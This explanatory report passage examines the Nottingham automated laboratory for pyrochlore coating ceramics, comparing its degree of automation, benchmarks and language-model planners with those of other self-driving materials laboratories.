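Coatings are deliberately made more porous than the group's pellets. At 15% porosity, the group's correction formula gives a coating of recipe 1 a conductivity of 1.62 W/mK, compared with 2.03 for the dense material. The real value could be even lower, because the formula suits small, rounded pores, and sprayed coatings also contain flat gaps between the flattened droplets. These gaps lie across the path of the heat and block it more effectively than rounded pores do.

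By the same formula, raising a coating's porosity from 10 to 20% lowers its conductivity by about 15%, whereas recipes 1 and 2 differ by only 6%. A change in spraying conditions could therefore outweigh the gain from a better composition, and a fair comparison would need coatings with similar pores. The benefit of the pores also fades as the coating sinters in service, while a less conductive ceramic keeps its advantage.

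### Testing how long a coating lasts

In a thermal cycling test, researchers repeatedly heat and cool a coated piece of metal until a set share of the ceramic has come off. A furnace heats the whole piece evenly. A burner rig is closer to engine conditions, because a flame heats the ceramic while air cools the metal behind it. With either method, the result depends on the bond coat and the spraying as well as the ceramic.

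In these tests, a coating that survived 1,000 one-hour cycles would occupy a furnace for about six weeks, longer than it would take to fire dozens of batches of pellets. Testing every recipe this way would be too slow for a self-driving search, which would have to use faster measurements to choose a few candidates for full testing. Properties such as toughness and thermal expansion would be better guides to durability than conductivity alone.

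To test resistance to CMAS, the molten glass that forms from sand and ash, researchers spread a measured amount of powdered glass on the ceramic and keep it hotter than the glass's melting point. They then cut through the sample, measure how deep the glass has penetrated and identify any new crystals. Tests on a pellet can show whether the ceramic reacts with the glass to form a protective layer, so they could come early in the search. But only tests on a sprayed coating can show whether that layer forms quickly enough to seal the pores.

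*Machine Learning to optimize durability of TBC columnar structure* (Vozar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) describes work led by GE Aerospace that also uses machine learning, in this case to make a coating last as long as possible by improving how it is sprayed. The coating is sprayed from a suspension and grows as upright columns. The gaps between the columns let the ceramic flex as the metal beneath it expands.

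At Oerlikon Metco, Kaufmann and colleagues combine thermodynamic models and AI with rapid experiments to search for new coating ceramics. They seek both durability and low conductivity, whereas the Nottingham software has so far targeted only low conductivity.

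## How much of the cycle runs without people, compared with other laboratories

The university says only that purpose-built software coordinates its dispenser, robotic arms and furnace. Published systems from other laboratories are therefore the best guide to what that software has to do.

### What coordinating software does

Many laboratories have electronic notebooks and sample databases, but these mostly record completed work. Coordinating software also sends commands to the equipment, turning a recipe, such as the shares of five rare earths, into volumes to dispense, movements for the robot arms and a temperature programme for the furnace.

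Instruments from different makers and decades use different connections and commands. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes an open-source system for running laboratories. The system uses drivers, small programs that translate a standard command for a particular machine, so replacing a furnace requires a new driver but no change to the recipe.

The software also has to schedule shared equipment. For example, an arm might pick up a new crucible and wait for a place in a full furnace. If the same arm has to empty the furnace, neither job can continue, which is called a deadlock. AlabOS, an earlier system for making solid materials, prevents deadlocks by reserving equipment for each task.

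Before sending commands, *UniLabOS* can test them in a simulated copy of the laboratory to find collisions and impossible movements. It also checks that each device is free. When an arm moves a sample, the system links the change in its records to a check that the sample moved. Without this check, a gripper could miss one crucible in a tray, and later measurements might be recorded under the wrong recipes.

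If the internet connection fails, a local computer continues the tasks already in its queue, which would matter during an overnight firing. People still set the goals, approve work and review the records.

### The Nottingham cycle, step by step

The table combines the October statement with the November preprint, on the assumption that the group still chooses materials the same way. "Not stated" means the university does not say whether the robotic system performs the step.

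| Step | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Set the permitted elements and search ranges | Manual | Researchers set them in the preprint |
| Predict conductivity and choose a recipe | Automated | Software does both in the preprint |
| Send the recipe to the robots | Not stated | Hussain calls further integration with planning an opportunity |
| Prepare the stock solutions | Not stated | No details published |
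| Dispense and mix the precursor solution | Automated | Part of the October demonstration |
| Load the furnace, control cooling and retrieve the sample | Automated | Part of the October demonstration |
| Mill the powder and press a pellet | Not stated | Manual in the preprint |
| Sinter the pellet | Not stated | Manual in the preprint |
| Measure structure, density and conductivity | Not stated | Manual in the preprint |
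| Return the result to the model | Not stated | Researchers do this in the preprint |

Testing is probably still a separate job, because the statement carried by AZoRobotics does not include it in its account of the demonstration. The statement could suggest otherwise, since it describes how researchers usually prepare, process and test samples, then says the team "has brought these tasks together".

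Sending recipes to the robots should be the easier step to automate. Recipe 3 needs six metal solutions, water and citric acid, so a person could type in the amounts within a few minutes. Measurement is much harder to automate because it requires pressing and sintering a pellet, taking an X-ray pattern, weighing the sample in air and water, and running a laser-flash test. Connecting the planning software to the dispenser would save little time if people still had to do all this in every round.

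### Strict and loose uses of "self-driving"

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for systems in which an algorithm selects the experiments and machines perform them without human intervention. *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2022), the journal paper on the palladium-film laboratory Ada, defines the term more loosely, as laboratories that combine automation and artificial intelligence to speed up the discovery and optimisation of materials.

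The Nottingham laboratory meets the loose definition, but nothing published so far shows that it meets the strict one. Hussain's remark about further integration suggests that it does not yet.

Other groups also use the term "self-driving" loosely. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a system for growing thin films in which a person carries every finished sample to the optical instrument. Software then analyses the measurement, changes the settings and starts the next run, so the person makes none of the decisions. If a robot carried the samples, the system could complete up to five runs in a row without help.

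In the Nottingham preprint, people carry samples, interpret the X-ray patterns, decide whether a conductivity value is valid and add it to the training data. "Automated sample preparation with active learning" describes what the group has shown more exactly than "self-driving", though "self-driving" is a fair name for what it is trying to build.

### How other laboratories compare

The entries for Ada come from MacLeod and colleagues. Those for Chicago's silver films come from *A Machine Learning Approach Capturing Hidden Parameters in Autonomous Thin-Film Deposition* (Zheng, Blake and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of a 2025 journal paper. Gaulin's *AI-Driven Lab Discovers 3D-Printable Alloys for Extreme Heat* reports on a University of Toronto laboratory. The two Berkeley projects are the A-Lab searches for lithium and sodium battery materials.

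| Laboratory | What is automated | Is the loop closed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, palladium films (2022) | Mixing, heating, measuring and choosing | Yes, for 40–60 experiments at a time | 253 experiments; processing temperature cut from 250 to about 190 °C |
| Chicago, silver films (2025) | Growing, measuring and choosing | Yes, for up to 72 samples | 38 films; seven optical targets met in an average of 2.3 attempts each |
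| Toronto, printable alloys (2026) | Choosing and metal printing; handling between steps not stated | Results return to the model; human involvement not stated | Six printable alloys after six rounds |
| Berkeley, lithium conductors (2026) | Making powders and choosing; measurement partly manual | Partly | 352 samples; success rate rose from 1.33% to 5.33% |
| Berkeley, sodium conductors (2026) | Making powders, identifying phases and choosing | Yes for crystal structure, no for conductivity | 18 promising compositions in 78 trials |
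| Nottingham, pyrochlores (2026) | Mixing, furnace handling and choosing, with the link between them not stated | Not shown | Several candidate materials |

Ada is the closest match to Nottingham in equipment and chemistry, but it makes a thin film on a glass slide at less than 300 °C. A robot then touches the film with a probe to measure its electrical conductance. In Chicago, lasers measure each silver film inside the vacuum chamber as it grows. Both teams could close the loop partly because their machines make samples that can be measured as they are, whereas Nottingham's powder must first be made into a dense pellet.

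In the Berkeley sodium search, described in *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information*, the X-ray results return to the planning software after each round, but the conductivity estimate comes from a fixed model built on 484 published measurements. Nottingham could set up a similar loop that checks only whether each recipe forms a pyrochlore. The loop could use X-ray patterns from the powder, and only the best candidates would be made into pellets. However, powder fired at 1,000 °C may not yet have the structure it would have after sintering at 1,600 °C.

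Toronto's laboratory has a similar purpose to Nottingham's, developing alloys for hot parts in aerospace and power generation. It also started with little data, having results from only 27 alloys. Gaulin reports that when one alloy cracked, the failure went into the data and the search moved back towards printable compositions. Nottingham's model, by contrast, could not use the two recipes that formed mixtures.

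The size of the improvement in the Toronto results depends on the comparison alloy. At 600 °C, one of the new alloys was 46.2% harder than an equal mixture of nickel, cobalt and chromium, but only 4.4% harder than Inconel 625, an established superalloy. For Nottingham, the equivalent test would be a comparison with gadolinium zirconate.

Some manual steps are deliberate. A fully automated line was technically feasible for the lithium search, but Fei and colleagues kept people involved in measurement, such as sealing each X-ray sample in film, because of cost, robustness and flexibility. A laboratory that makes a few samples a day may gain little from automating a job that takes a person five minutes.

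### Speed, independence and repeatability

Samples per day is the simplest measure of a laboratory's performance, but the differences among the laboratories compared here mostly reflect how long their materials must be heated. Ada makes about two samples an hour, or up to 48 a day, while the Berkeley lithium laboratory makes six or seven a day. Tohoku University's steel system could process 108 a day, not counting heat treatment.

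How long a system can run without help is a better measure of its autonomy. Ada can run 40 to 60 experiments, or 20 to 30 hours at its usual rate, before people have to restock its vials, pipette tips and slides. People also clean the glass slides.

A laboratory also has to get the same result from the same recipe. Zheng and colleagues tested this by growing 24 silver films with identical settings. The share of light the films reflected at one wavelength had a standard deviation of 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small differences in the glass and the vacuum chamber probably caused the variation.

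That spread is large compared with the team's target of coming within 0.025 of a requested value. If the results follow a bell curve, even perfectly chosen settings would succeed only about 32% of the time. The team therefore grows a thin calibration layer at the start of each film and uses its reflectivity to adjust the remaining growth. This reduced the unexplained spread to 0.032, which would raise the success rate to about 56%.

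In the experiment, the system needed an average of 2 attempts to hit each single-wavelength target, compared with 3.6 in a control run without the calibration layer or active learning. Because the control run removed both, it does not show how much each contributed.

Nottingham has a similar problem, since its two pellets of recipe 3 differed by about 40% in thermal diffusivity. If single-phase pellets of the same recipe also vary that much, making pellets more consistent would help more than improving the planning software.

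### How many experiments the software saves

Adesiji and colleagues review two measures of how much a planning algorithm helps. The acceleration factor compares the number of experiments needed to reach the same result:

AF = experiments needed by the reference method ÷ experiments needed by active learning

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments. For thermal conductivity, where lower is better, it would be:

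EF = lowest value found by the reference method ÷ lowest value found by active learning

If random choice took 30 samples to find a zirconate below 1.6 W/mK and active learning took 10, the acceleration factor would be 3. If the best values after 10 samples were 1.8 W/mK for random choice and 1.6 W/mK for active learning, the enhancement factor would be 1.125.

The materials limit how high the enhancement factor can be. If a typical zirconate has a thermal conductivity of 2.0 W/mK and the best possible one 1.5, no algorithm can achieve an enhancement factor above 1.33. The acceleration factor would therefore be the more useful measure for Nottingham.

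Across the studies in the review, the acceleration factor ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. This is good evidence that active learning usually beats choosing experiments at random, but much weaker evidence that a self-driving laboratory works six times as fast as a researcher.

Of 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues found by searching for "self-driving lab", only 40% reported any benchmark, and groups with disappointing results may be less likely to publish them. Most of the comparisons are simulations. Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors listed in the review come from physical experiments carried out with both methods. The factor of 100 comes from a simulation that used Ada's data but left out experimental noise.

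Comparisons between guided searches and human choice are even rarer. The list has only one, a simulated search for the best value of a single temperature. People needed 13 or 14 trials, about 1.3 times as many as the 10 the software needed. According to the review, the software's advantage should be larger in problems with more variables, where human intuition is less reliable.

A larger test partly supports that expectation. It compared an optimiser with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser overtook them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

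Nottingham's four recipes may therefore be too few for its algorithm to show an advantage. In the reviewed studies, the benefit over random choice peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable. A recipe with five rare earths has four independent shares, which suggests a peak at 40 to 80 samples. Random choice can also find good recipes with few samples. Fourteen random samples have an even chance of including at least one from the best 5% of recipes, and four have a 19% chance.

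Counting experiments can also mislead when a furnace holds many samples. If active learning chooses two recipes per firing while random search fills all eight places, random search tests four times as many samples per firing. Active learning would then need an acceleration factor above 4 to finish in fewer firings. Larger batches would reduce this disadvantage, as would counting the work of making and measuring each pellet.

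Adding scientific knowledge to the model can further reduce the number of experiments needed. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for the heat treatment that gives a nickel–titanium alloy the highest transformation temperature, the point at which its crystal structure changes. A model that included an approximate rule for how atoms diffuse came close to the theoretical maximum in about 15 rounds, while a standard model had not reached that value after 30. Nottingham could try giving its model the known link between size disorder and conductivity.

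### What Nottingham would need to publish

A fair comparison with these laboratories would need the following figures:

- the number of runs attempted, the number completed without help and the reason for each intervention;
- the longest unattended run, and the hours of human work per sample, including restocking and cleaning;
- samples per day from dispensing to a measured conductivity, with the furnace's batch size;
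- the spread in composition and conductivity among repeated samples of one recipe;
- the number of samples needed to reach a chosen conductivity by active learning, by random choice and by an experienced ceramicist, all with the same permitted elements.

The reliability figures would not require a huge number of runs. Thirty in a row without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%. The last comparison would take much longer, because each method would need its own samples and preferably several repeats. MacLeod and colleagues repeated Ada's search four times, with more than 50 guided experiments in each.

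An easier first step would be to replay the search on existing data. The group has measured more than 20 of its own materials, so it could hide their conductivities and count how many each method has to reveal before finding the best material. But with so few materials, the result would depend heavily on luck.

### Language models as planners

Some laboratories now use large language models to choose experiments. In the Berkeley lithium search, Fei and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 in two main roles. One agent looked for results that differed from those of similar samples, proposed an explanation and designed an experiment to test it. Another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to new compositions. After 289 samples, the team added a Bayesian optimisation model that suggested 40 candidates at a time for the language model to choose from and adjust.

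A planner like this could use information that Nottingham's random forest cannot. For example, from a report that recipe 3 had formed two phases, it could suggest a cause and propose a new recipe or firing schedule to test that explanation.

The forest is easier to check, however, because anyone with its code and data can recalculate a score, whereas a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its suggestion. Fei and colleagues separated the two kinds of reasoning partly to make each proposal easier to trace.

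Their results are encouraging but rest on few successes. The success rate rose from 1.33% to 5.33%, which means one success in the first 75 samples that the agents proposed and four in the last 75. If the chance of success had not changed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 37% of the time. Most of the last 75 samples also came after the team added the Bayesian model, so any improvement may not be due entirely to the language model.

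Language models can also help build the laboratory. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that make a simulated copy of a laboratory from photographs, write the control programs and practise robot movements before trying them on real equipment. Once a procedure works reliably, the system saves it as an ordinary program that runs without the language model unless something unexpected happens.

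In a test by Bai and colleagues that made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, a person supplied the initial information and approved the plan. The system carried out 236 liquid-handling commands and 19 robotic steps. It tested a preset grid of conditions, so the experiment is evidence that agents can connect equipment, but not that they can choose good recipes. The Nottingham team has concentrated on the same problem of connecting equipment, but Bai and colleagues heated their samples to only 60 °C.
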